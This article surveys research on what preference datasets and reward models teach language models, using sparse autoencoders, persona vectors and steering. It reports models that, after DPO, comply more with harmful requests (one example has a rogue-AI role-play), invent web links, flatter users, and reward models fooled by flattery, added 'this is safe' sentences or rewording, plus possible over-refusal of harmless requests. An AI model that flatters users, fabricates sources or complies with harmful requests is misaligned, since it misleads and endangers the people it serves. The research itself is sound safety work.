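The table lists one of the most favoured and one of the most penalized features in each dataset, with each feature's effect on win rate in percentage points after controlling for length.

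| Dataset | Source of the comparisons | Favoured | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Conversations about values, one model | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations about help and harm | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
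| PRISM | Contentious topics, 21 models | Informative answers of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Upvotes on people's comments | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Responses to harmful requests | Long, reflective answers (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | A mixture used to train open models | Fluent, coherent language (+43) | Short, minimal answers (−34) |

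The penalty on refusals is the largest effect on LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the feature was strongest and found that one response usually declined a toxic request, correctly in their view, while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points. That effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused cannot fully explain it.

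The full list of features in the 2025 preprint by Movva and colleagues makes these findings harder to interpret. Another LMArena feature, labelled as producing explicit content instead of refusing, has an effect of only one point. The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, but only 8.8% contain an explicit refusal, so it probably also covers evasive answers. On Reddit, a feature labelled as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote gains 29 points, while one labelled as a detailed answer of several sentences loses 10. From the labels alone, a reader could conclude either that Reddit users like detail or that they dislike it.

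In HH-RLHF, annotators penalized uncertainty and preferred direct advice to clarifying questions. They may have wanted only a useful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their labels never to admit doubt. Movva and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

The most surprising result is in Community Alignment, where responses that emphasize environmental sustainability lose 34 points. Annotators seem to have been rejecting irrelevant advice. In one example, a user who wanted ideas for a formal outfit got a lecture on renting and thrift shopping. In another, a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider its environmental impact first. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could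 still learn to penalize sustainability in general, including in answers to people who ask about it.

### Conflicts between datasets and between annotators

Each dataset has its own SAE, so the feature lists are hard to compare directly. Movva and colleagues therefore chose a dozen general features and had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed each feature more, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Several features help a response in some datasets and hurt it in others. Flippant jokes, for example, help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, the feature PRISM's annotators penalize most. Reddit users favour a critical stance that stresses harms, but Community Alignment's annotators do not.

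Developers often pool such datasets. The reward model usually gets no record of which dataset a pair came from, so opposite preferences may partly cancel. Or it may infer the source from the prompt's style, and learn to reward jokes in reply to anything that reads like a forum post. Which happens probably depends on how different the prompts are. The datasets also conflict on safety. Fulfilling a harmful request loses 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF, but in the Tulu 3 mixture a feature labelled as fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines gains 10.

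Annotators within one dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over prose is among the strongest on average and also varies most from person to person. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. A language model trained to maximise a single reward score based on everyone's votes will tend to give those people lists.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo as annotators of the same 10,000 conversations. All three favoured longer and more formatted responses, experts least and GPT-4 Turbo most. Replacing human annotators with an AI judge could therefore push a model further towards long, formatted responses.

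### Asking a language model for the principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an older approach that doesn't use an SAE. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. The inverse method starts with choices that annotators have already made and looks for a short list of principles from which a model can reconstruct those choices.

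A language model reads one labelled pair of responses at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite response. The researchers cluster the proposals, keep one from each cluster, and have a model apply each remaining principle to the whole dataset. They discard principles that predict the labels poorly or apply to less than a tenth of the pairs, and rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions. In one test, they reversed every label in a set of ordinary human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles, and with 66% when it followed principles extracted from 65 other reversed pairs.

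The method finds some of the same habits. A principle favouring numbered lists predicted 62% of the choices it applied to on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and 72% on PRISM. The two datasets conflict on a principle favouring neutrality over information, which was right 58% of the time on PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each. With length controlled, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant predictors, against 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 principles. With both sets in the same regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21, so each method contributes something that the other lacks. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Inverse Constitutional AI had eight significant predictors in the joint regression and WIMHF had four. Inverse Constitutional AI's principles tend to be broad, such as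 answering with creativity and clarity, and on LMArena they missed both annotators' preference for formatting and the penalty on refusals. The rule about a tenth of the pairs may explain why they missed the penalty, since explicit refusals appear in fewer pairs than that, but it cannot explain why they missed formatting, which differs in 45% of pairs.

*Feedback Forensics* is more direct for someone who already has a list of traits to check. An AI annotator marks which response in each pair shows each trait more. A trait's score is the annotator's agreement with the human choices, corrected for chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait applies. On a sample of LMArena data, structured formatting scored 0.17 and refusing scored −0.05. The refusal score roughly agrees with the other method's result, since a 31-point penalty in 16% of pairs comes to 0.31 × 0.16, or about 0.05.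 But *Feedback Forensics* gives a strong preference about a rare event a smaller number than the other method does, which can make the preference look unimportant, and rare events are often the ones that matter for safety.

### Why a model can learn a correlate

These regressions don't show why annotators chose as they did. Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with the choices but may not cause them, and Inverse Constitutional AI gives the same warning. Finding the cause would take an experiment, such as showing annotators the same answer with and without its bullet points. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence of this kind for one trait, finding that the assertiveness of a text skews how often annotators perceive factual errors in it.

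However, the distinction matters less for predicting what a model might learn, because a reward model can learn to reward a feature that annotators ignored. Suppose that annotators always choose the more accurate answer and ignore layout, and that when only one answer has bullets, it is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs. The bulleted answer therefore wins 70% of those comparisons. A reward model that cannot judge accuracy lowers its average loss on them from 0.69 to 0.61 by giving bulleted answers an extra 0.85 points.

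*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for DPO. It divides the properties of a response into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which do not. In its simplified model, the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of both kinds. Training can put weight on a spurious feature if preferred responses have more of it on average or if it correlates with a core feature. More pairs from the same source would not change either condition.

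A feature that WIMHF lists as correlating with annotators' choices is therefore a reasonable warning even if no annotator had it in mind, although a model may not learn it. The list is less useful for deciding how to fix the data. If annotators dislike sustainability advice only where it is irrelevant, the remedy is to add pairs in which it is relevant. Reversing the existing labels would teach the model to give the advice where it is irrelevant.

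### Reversing the votes against refusals

Reversing labels makes more sense for the LMArena refusals, where the developers object to the votes themselves. Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the edited data and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

Without the edits, the reward model identified the right response in 8.9% of the safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer the unsafe answer. After the labels on 1,000 pairs, chosen by ranking their feature values, were reversed, its accuracy rose to 46.2%. Its scores on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The edit was small, since the data came from two LMArena releases of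 about 100,000 and 140,000 conversations before filtering.

Reversing the 1,000 votes also changes LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks models by such votes. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The researchers tested the reward model but did not train a chatbot with it. The reward model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong, so a chatbot trained with it could learn a lot of unsafe behaviour. The reward model could also have learned from the reversed pairs to favour refusals in general, in which case the chatbot might refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

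## Predicting from the data what a model will learn

A list of rewarded features does not show how training will change a chatbot, because the model may not learn some of the features and may exaggerate others. Bhalla and colleagues try to forecast the change before DPO begins. They run the preference pairs through the SFT model that DPO will start from, and use an SAE on its activations to find the concepts that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of the work, contrasts this with having a language model read the dataset and guess what training will pick up, since the SAE shows which concepts the SFT model itself computes from the text.

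In one procedure, the researchers start from groups of response features and look for the parts of the dataset where the labels reward or penalize those features. In the other, they start from groups of prompts and look for what the labels reward in responses to those prompts.

### Starting from response features

The SAE has about 65,000 features, and many are too narrow to describe a behaviour. For example, bold type on a web page and bold type in a mathematical document might each have their own feature. The researchers therefore group features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gives 814 clusters.

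For each response, they measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and count the feature as present if the share is above 1%. Each cluster then gets a signed score for each pair:

u = (features present only in the preferred response − features present only in the rejected response) / features in the cluster

Suppose a cluster of ten features covers lists and headings. If four of them are present only in answer A about bread and one only in answer B, the cluster scores 0.3. Counting presence rather than strength keeps a single very active feature from dominating the score, and the threshold excludes a feature that fires on only one word of a long answer.

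The next step is to group pairs with similar content and look for groups where a cluster's score is unusual. Bhalla and colleagues group the pairs by each cluster's total activity across both responses, regardless of which one won. Grouping by u would be circular, since the groups would then differ in u by construction. With total activity, two pairs about graphic content can land in the same group even if a refusal won in one and lost in the other, and which side usually wins in that group depends on the labels. This gives 512 groups from about 247,000 pairs, after the researchers set aside the 5% with the least SAE activity.

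For each combination of a group and a cluster, the effect is

Δ = average u inside the group − average u in the rest of the dataset

The researchers compare each group with the rest of the dataset rather than with zero, because many clusters score slightly above zero everywhere. This can happen simply because preferred responses are longer, so more of their features cross the threshold. If lists score 0.05 among cookery questions and 0.05 everywhere else, the labels reward lists no more in cookery than elsewhere. However, a habit that the labels reward equally throughout the dataset has a Δ of zero in every group, so finding it requires looking at the average of u itself.

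A Welch test compares the effect with the variation to be expected by chance:

z = Δ / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs inside and outside the group, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of u in each. Welch's two-sample test allows the standard deviations to differ. The median group has 401 pairs and the largest has 2,025. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and Δ is 0.02, z is 2.0 in the median group and 4.5 in the largest, although the effect is equally small in both. Bhalla and colleagues therefore don't rank their findings by z unless the user asks.

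They rank the findings with a split-half check instead. They compute Δ separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows of the dataset, drop any finding whose signs differ, and rank the rest by the smaller of the two effects. The sign check is lenient, since pure noise passes it half the time and there are up to 416,768 combinations to test. The ranking does more to screen out noise. Neither step handles repeated templates well. If one template produced 300 nearly identical pairs, about 150 would fall in each half, and the effect would appear to replicate.

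### Starting from prompts

The prompt procedure shows which kinds of requests a dataset rewards a model for refusing. Knowing only that the dataset rewards refusals in general is not very useful, because rewarding them on dangerous requests strengthens a safeguard, while rewarding them on ordinary requests for advice makes the model needlessly unhelpful.

It uses two sets of feature clusters. Prompt clusters contain features that tend to occur in the same prompts. Response clusters contain features whose preferred-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together across the dataset. For each prompt cluster, the researchers select the pairs whose prompts express it most strongly and compare the response differences in those pairs with those in all the other pairs, using the same subtraction and the same kind of two-sample statistic. They measure the differences in units of each feature's standard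 deviation so that rare and common features count equally.

The output is a ranked list of hypotheses, for example that preferred responses comply more when the prompt asks for taboo fiction. GPT-5 mini writes a description of each cluster from sample texts. These descriptions help people browse the list but don't affect the statistics.

### How well the forecasts matched

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and then, using DPO, on its preference pairs. They had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and ran the SAE on both sets of answers. If the forecasts were right, clusters that the labels favoured would be more common after DPO.

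The response-feature procedure's forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9), compared with 58% for the prompt procedure. Bhalla and colleagues expected the prompt forecasts to do worse, because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

The score of 0.9 is a weaker result than it sounds, because DPO is designed to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones and the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs. A low score would have meant that training had barely worked or that the SAE was measuring very little. The paper also used the same SAE to make the forecast and measure the outcome. If a cluster labelled as refusals actually responds to short answers, it will do so in both the dataset and the trained model's answers, so the two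 numbers can agree even though the label is wrong. A more independent test would use new prompts and score the answers without the SAE. Anyone repeating the work would also have to determine which layer the SAE reads, since the paper gives it as 24 in one place and 20 in another.

Bhalla and colleagues tested a few forecasts more independently, choosing the most interesting or egregious ones. All of these came true to some degree. It is unknown how many of the less striking forecasts would also hold up outside the SAE.

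### Weaker refusals

The response-feature procedure found groups of pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. According to Goodfire, many of these requests used fiction as an excuse. In one, the user asked the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer for an unnamed substance. The preferred response played along, and the rejected one declined.

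The researchers then ran standard safety benchmarks on four models before and after DPO. Three of the models were trained on Dolci and the largest on the Tulu 3 preference mixture.

| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% | 40.4% → 43.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% | 54.1% → 62.9% |
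| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% |

All four models gave more harmful responses after DPO. They also answered more harmless requests, so they seem to have learned a general willingness to comply from the preference pairs. That willingness is an improvement on most prompts but a serious fault on some. A developer who measured only accuracy and needless refusals would have judged all four runs successful.

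This forecast is the best supported. The benchmarks don't depend on the SAE, and the effect appears in models of very different sizes, although it is small in Olmo 3 7B. The Tulu 3 result is also consistent with Movva and colleagues' finding that Tulu 3 data favours fulfilling prohibited requests.

The way Ai2 built Dolci may be part of the cause. Some pairs ranked a large model's response above a very small model's by default, so when the large model complied with a request and the small one declined, the label favoured compliance, even if declining was right.

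### Habits confined to certain prompts

The prompt procedure turned up narrower habits, and Bhalla and colleagues tested four of them in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts each.

Invented links increased the most. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, such as stereotypes in healthcare, Dolci's preferred responses often included web addresses. The SFT model produced 37 links that did not open, and the DPO model produced 412. A few of these may be real pages that reject automated requests, but the researchers checked by hand and found that the links were almost always made up. The labels had rewarded answers that looked well sourced, and a model can imitate that look without having real sources.

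The second habit was flattering users in conversations about physics. In one Dolci pair, a user complained that nobody had ever explained what a photon is. The preferred response called this concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected one went straight to a definition. The researchers wrote physics prompts full of fake equations and had GPT-5.5 rate how much each answer praised the user, on a scale from 1 to 7. DPO raised the average from 1.32 to 2.18, which is still fairly low. Goodfire's staff had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic overall, but their general sycophancy tests had shown almost no change. Without the prompt clusters, they would probably have concluded that Dolci did not increase sycophancy.

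The third was recognizing benchmarks. Given a description of an AI benchmark with the name removed, the model named the right one 8% of the time before DPO and 25% afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues worry that a model with this knowledge can't be evaluated reliably. The test doesn't show that, because a model can know a benchmark's name without knowing any of its answers. In the relevant Dolci pairs, the question is which dataset suits a research idea, and the preferred response explains the choice at length while the rejected one gives only a name. DPO may have made the model talk about datasets more readily without teaching it anything new about them.

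The last was a genre of fan fiction in which characters bathe in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. A score for the genre's typical elements rose from 3.26 to 3.87. This habit is the least worrying of the four, but it shows that the method can find behaviours nobody would have thought to test for. Attempts to train the four habits away had limited success.

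### Forecasting a model's values

In July 2026, another group of researchers reported a broader attempt to forecast which values a model favours when they conflict. Their test has 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. A language model judges how far an answer favours each of the two values, using sample answers that range from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. The researchers treated each question as a match between two values and ranked all 265 with the Bradley-Terry model.

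They followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the base model through two rounds of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its values changed most in the second round of SFT and in DPO. The SFT round moved the model towards cautious values such as age-appropriateness, and DPO moved it part of the way back, towards values such as luxury and sexual freedom. Reinforcement learning changed the model's values little, probably because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. The shift during DPO is consistent with the weaker refusals that Bhalla and colleagues measured.

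To forecast such shifts, the researchers turned every training example into a vector in three different ways:

- **Gradients:** the direction in which the training loss would push the model's activations.
- **Activations:** the preferred response's activations minus the rejected one's for DPO, or the dataset response's minus those of the model's own answer for SFT.
- **Text embeddings:** the same kind of difference, computed with a separate embedding model.

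They built a vector for each value from the test's sample answers, and averaged the dot product of the two over the whole dataset:

forecast for a value = average of (example vector · value vector)

The number is hard to interpret on its own because a value's vector may contain something generic that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore ranked the 265 forecasts and compared that ranking with the ranking of actual changes, for several models and datasets.

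Most of the rank correlations were positive. Activations were the most consistent and worked best for DPO, while embeddings worked better for SFT. Activations also had an advantage on narrow data. For example, training on buggy code made a model give less weight to some safety-related values. Embeddings registered only ordinary programming questions and missed this change, but activations forecast it moderately well. This comparison gives some support to Goodfire's argument for looking at data through the model, but only for certain kinds of data. A random 1% of each dataset gave nearly the same forecasts as the whole.

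A positive correlation is easier to achieve here than the number 265 suggests, because the sample answers most in favour of some values are refusals. Respecting intellectual property, for instance, often means declining to copy something. A model that refuses less will therefore move down on dozens of values at once. The researchers scored each value by how often its most favourable sample answers were refusals. For many commercial models, this score alone correlated strongly with the model's ranking of values, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

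After they rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the changes in values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. In the activations, two directions accounted for much of the variation between values, one from safe to unsafe and one from emotion to logic. A forecast that gets the safety direction right will order many of the 265 values correctly without any information specific to each one. The forecasts sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain, and they also predicted whether refusals would rise or fall, which the refusal scores cannot do.

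The method predicted that training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF would make Olmo safer, because the preferred responses in that data are safer than the rejected ones. Olmo became less safe instead, because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what it would have written itself, and training made its responses more like them.

Another experiment also showed that a model's starting point affects what it learns. The researchers trained Olmo's SFT model on a smaller set of its DPO pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels reversed the sign of the differences between the responses but not their size. The swapped labels, which favoured refusals, changed the model's values more, and more predictably, than the original labels did. Olmo had just learned caution from its SFT data, and that caution was easier to strengthen than to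 undo.

The researchers call their results on prediction somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations are too simple.

### Why one study succeeded and the other did not

Both studies find that DPO on Dolci makes a model less cautious, but they reach different conclusions about how predictable training is. Most of the difference probably comes from what they tried to predict. Bhalla and colleagues forecast features of answers to Dolci prompts, and DPO changes those features almost directly. The other study tried to predict changes in values. Such a change has to carry over to new questions, and a language model using a rubric then has to detect it.

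The measures of success also differ. A few formatting clusters that change a lot can produce a high R² even if the forecasts for the other clusters are poor. A rank correlation gives every value the same weight, and when most values change by similar amounts, small errors can reorder them. Bhalla and colleagues report one DPO run, whereas the values researchers report many training runs, including SFT on narrow subjects such as finance and sport.

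The SAE procedures would be worth running on the HH-RLHF pairs that made the values forecast wrong. The score u would probably produce the same error, because it compares the preferred response only with the rejected one, not with what the model would have written.

### Screening data with persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The version in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. For harmlessness, one prompt describes a safe assistant that refuses harmful requests, and its opposite describes an assistant that helps with anything. The model answers 30 questions under each prompt, which gives 150 activation vectors for each set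 of prompts. The persona vector v is the difference between the two sets' average activation vectors, scaled to length 1.

To screen a dataset for SFT, Chen and colleagues compare its responses with the model's own:

projection difference = average of [h(dataset response) − h(model's own response)] · v

Here h is a response's activation vector. A positive result means the data show more of the trait than the model's own responses already do, so training should increase it. The subtraction deals with the problem seen with HH-RLHF, but it requires the model to answer the prompts first.

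There is some evidence that such scores pick out the right examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) filtered datasets that were known to make models misbehave broadly, and measured how sycophantic Qwen2.5-7B became after training on the remaining examples. Filtering by projection difference beat influence functions, an older method that estimates each example's effect from gradients, in every setting. The vectors also seem to be stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. A developer could therefore prepare a screen long before preference training starts.

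Persona-style scores are less reliable for predicting what preference training does to a model as a whole. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) computed a sycophancy vector for each of three open model families and projected samples of their training data onto it. In all three families, the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones, which suggests that preference training should have increased sycophancy. On three benchmarks per family, sycophancy rose in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It fell in four and stayed the same in one.

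Comparing each family's preference data with its own SFT data fits these results better. OLMo 3 was the only family whose preference data scored clearly higher than its SFT data, 0.066 against 0.052, and the only one in which sycophancy rose on all three benchmarks. Preference data may do little to make a model more sycophantic if they are no more sycophantic than the SFT data it was just trained on. With three families this could easily be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the HH-RLHF failure.

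Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is in place by the end of SFT, where the models see 7 to 43 times as many examples as in preference training. This corrects the common view that people's liking for flattery is the main cause, and it may explain why scores on Goodfire's general sycophancy tests hardly changed. Preference training may still contribute indirectly, because many of the SFT responses were written by other models that had been through it themselves.

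The vectors also may not measure sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain personas, named individuals and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", which suggests that the vectors partly track a cheerful tone. Adding the vector to OLMo 3's activations raised its judged sycophancy by only 0.8 points out of 100, well within the margin of error, but subtracting it lowered the score by 11 points.

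### Simulating training without doing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, compute a steering vector directly from the training data, without a trait vector. They run the training examples through the model before it trains on them, average the activations at the last token, and add this average, scaled by α, to the model's activations while it answers test questions. Its answers should then resemble those it would give after training on the data.

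They tried this on fine-tuning data that give a model a preference for a target that never appears in the data. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in these datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
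| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of the forecasts are close. The one for Reagan has the right direction but misses nearly all of the effect, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Increasing α does not fix the Reagan forecast, because at α = 3 the model begins to produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from a range of values for α, and a developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which value to trust. The method takes about 450 seconds of computing time, against 1,700 to 2,500 for actual training, but at this accuracy it can only suggest what to test. It also requires someone to think of asking about Reagan.

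Persona vectors have the same limitation. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight of them to screen two sets of training texts that taught Qwen3.6-27B the same seven false facts in different ways, one of which made the model misaligned. All eight vectors had perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the harmful texts for every fact. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected the misalignment or just the way those texts were written. They add that a screen with eight fixed traits cannot flag a problem nobody has anticipated. SAE clusters do not require a list of traits, which is how Bhalla and colleagues came across the fan fiction.

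## Looking inside reward models

In RLHF, preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. The reward model may have missed some patterns in the data and exaggerated others. The policy also writes responses unlike any in the dataset, and the preference pairs do not show how the reward model will score them. Researchers can investigate both what the reward model learned and how it scores new responses by examining its activations.

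The most direct test is to remove a feature and score the response again. If h is the activation vector at one layer, z the value of an SAE feature and v its direction, then

effect of the feature = r(h) − r(h − z · v)

where r stands for the rest of the reward model, from that layer to the final score. A positive effect means that the feature was raising the reward. In the bread pair, this test could show how much of response A's lead depends on a feature for bullet points, which the label alone cannot.

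A study posted on a web forum in 2024 ran this test on an open reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. Several features raised or lowered the reward for no good reason. Web addresses lowered it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised it, and so did telling the user that they were right and the model was wrong. The dataset's responses probably never contain that exact thank-you phrase, so someone reading the pairs would have had no reason to suspect this effect. However, removing the features often explained only part of the change in reward. The study also did not compare SAEs with the less laborious method of reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common and editing an answer to test the guess.

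### Choosing data to remove

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's features to decide which training pairs to delete. They trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations at the ends of sentences, because safety usually depends on a whole statement rather than a single word.

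Each feature's score compares its total activation over all preferred responses, h⁺, with its total over all rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting high scores. With C = 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02, although both are three times as active in preferred responses as in rejected ones. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, for their relevance to safety. The researchers used 32 that received the top rating.

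A large score shows that a feature's activity differs between preferred and rejected responses, but not that the feature affects the reward. As a small check, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one feature, related to refusing harmful requests, by five. The average reward for 20 preferred safety responses rose by 1.04 points, which shows that this feature does affect the reward. The average for 20 ordinary chat responses rose by only 0.02 points, but this result is less informative because an inactive feature stays at zero when multiplied.

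The researchers score each response by adding up the activations of its safe features, subtracting those of its unsafe features, and dividing by the response's length. The pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's. A low score for the pair suggests that the label favours the less safe response.

Deleting the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger. Deleting a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively. Chat accuracy also rose, from 89.4% to 90.8% for the smaller model and from 89.1% to 90.9% for the larger, but random deletion raised it slightly more.

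The gain in safety is modest and depends on the settings. Shi and colleagues also tried eleven variations on the smaller model, such as a different layer or number of features. At the same 4% deletion rate, these averaged 92.9%, and three did worse than deleting nothing. The researchers found stronger evidence that the features matter when they used the same scores to damage the training data on purpose. Safety accuracy fell sharply, while chat accuracy hardly changed.

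Some low-scoring pairs are mislabelled, but others are correct. In one pair, the user asks how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, and the label favours the response that helps. In another, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the label rightly favours writing advice over a refusal. Deleting pairs like the second would leave the reward model with fewer examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

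### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

A reward model can rank two responses correctly, then reverse the ranking after someone rewords them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zürich, tests how easily this happens. In one test, GPT-4o replaced the words that most influenced the score with near-synonyms, for up to 15 rounds or until the ranking flipped. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response (for example, that it might be harmful or misleading) and an assurance to the worse one that it was safe and helpful.

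Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model, was vulnerable to both rewording and added sentences. Among the HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs it had ranked correctly, rewording flipped 41% and the added sentences flipped 36%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rewording flipped 63% and the added sentences flipped 85%.

These are worst-case rates, because the researchers searched for wording that would cause a flip. The model also ranked only 62% of the HH-RLHF pairs correctly before any changes, so many of its margins were probably small. The added sentences are a less convincing test than the rewording. The researchers count them as preserving the meaning, but a careful reader might reasonably mark down a response that describes itself as misleading.

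The researchers then averaged each SAE feature over the tokens of a response, took the absolute difference between the two responses, and trained a small classifier on these differences to distinguish flipped pairs from the originals. For reworded HH-RLHF pairs, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time. A classifier trained on the raw activations was right 50.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Most SAE features hardly changed under rewording, and a small group changed a lot. The researchers call these stable and unstable features.

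That gap is surprising because the SAE computes its features from the same activations, and classifiers built on SAE features have not generally outperformed those built on raw activations. The gap may arise because the SAE extracts features at each token before averaging, whereas averaging raw activations can hide a brief spike. The classifier also seems to have partly learned GPT-4o's style, since its accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording.

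Neither of the paper's two repairs retrains the reward model. Suppression finds the 200 features whose activity rises most in altered responses and sets them almost to zero. Correction leaves the activations alone and adds a learned term to the score:

corrected reward = r(x, y) + w · LayerNorm(z) + b

Here z is the response's full list of feature values, and LayerNorm rescales them to a standard range. Training chooses w and b to restore the correct order of altered pairs while keeping the added term near zero on ordinary pairs. The researchers fitted each repair separately for rewording and for added sentences, so some entries in the table are ranges. All the figures except those for RewardBench 2 are for HH-RLHF pairs that the model originally ranked correctly. RewardBench 2 is a broader and harder successor to RewardBench.

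| Reward model | Repair | Reworded pairs recovered | Pairs with added sentences recovered | Ordinary pairs still correct | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama, 8B | Suppression | 30% | 25% | 84–86% | 81% |
| Llama, 8B | Correction | 21% | 81% | 94–96% | 86–87% |
| Qwen, 4B | None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen, 4B | Suppression | 44% | 61% | 75–77% | 58–60% |
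| Qwen, 4B | Correction | 33% | 95% | 94% | 83% |

Correction works well against added sentences and reduces general accuracy only slightly. It still recovered 69% of the Llama model's flipped pairs when the researchers used new sentences with a different vocabulary. It works poorly against rewording, recovering 20.5% of the flipped pairs but breaking 6.2% of the ordinary ones. Among pairs like these, it helps only if rewording has flipped more than about 23% of them. Ordinary variation in wording may well flip fewer when nobody is searching for a flip.

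Suppression has greater drawbacks, and for rewording it hardly matters which features are suppressed. In another of the paper's models, suppressing 200 random features recovered 34.8% of the reworded pairs, compared with 35.4% for the selected features. The unstable features therefore help to detect rewording, but there is little evidence that they make the reward model vulnerable to it.

### Building readable features into the score

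Some researchers design reward models so that nobody has to work out afterwards which features matter. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, present one called SARM. They cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, apply an SAE to the activation of the last token, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

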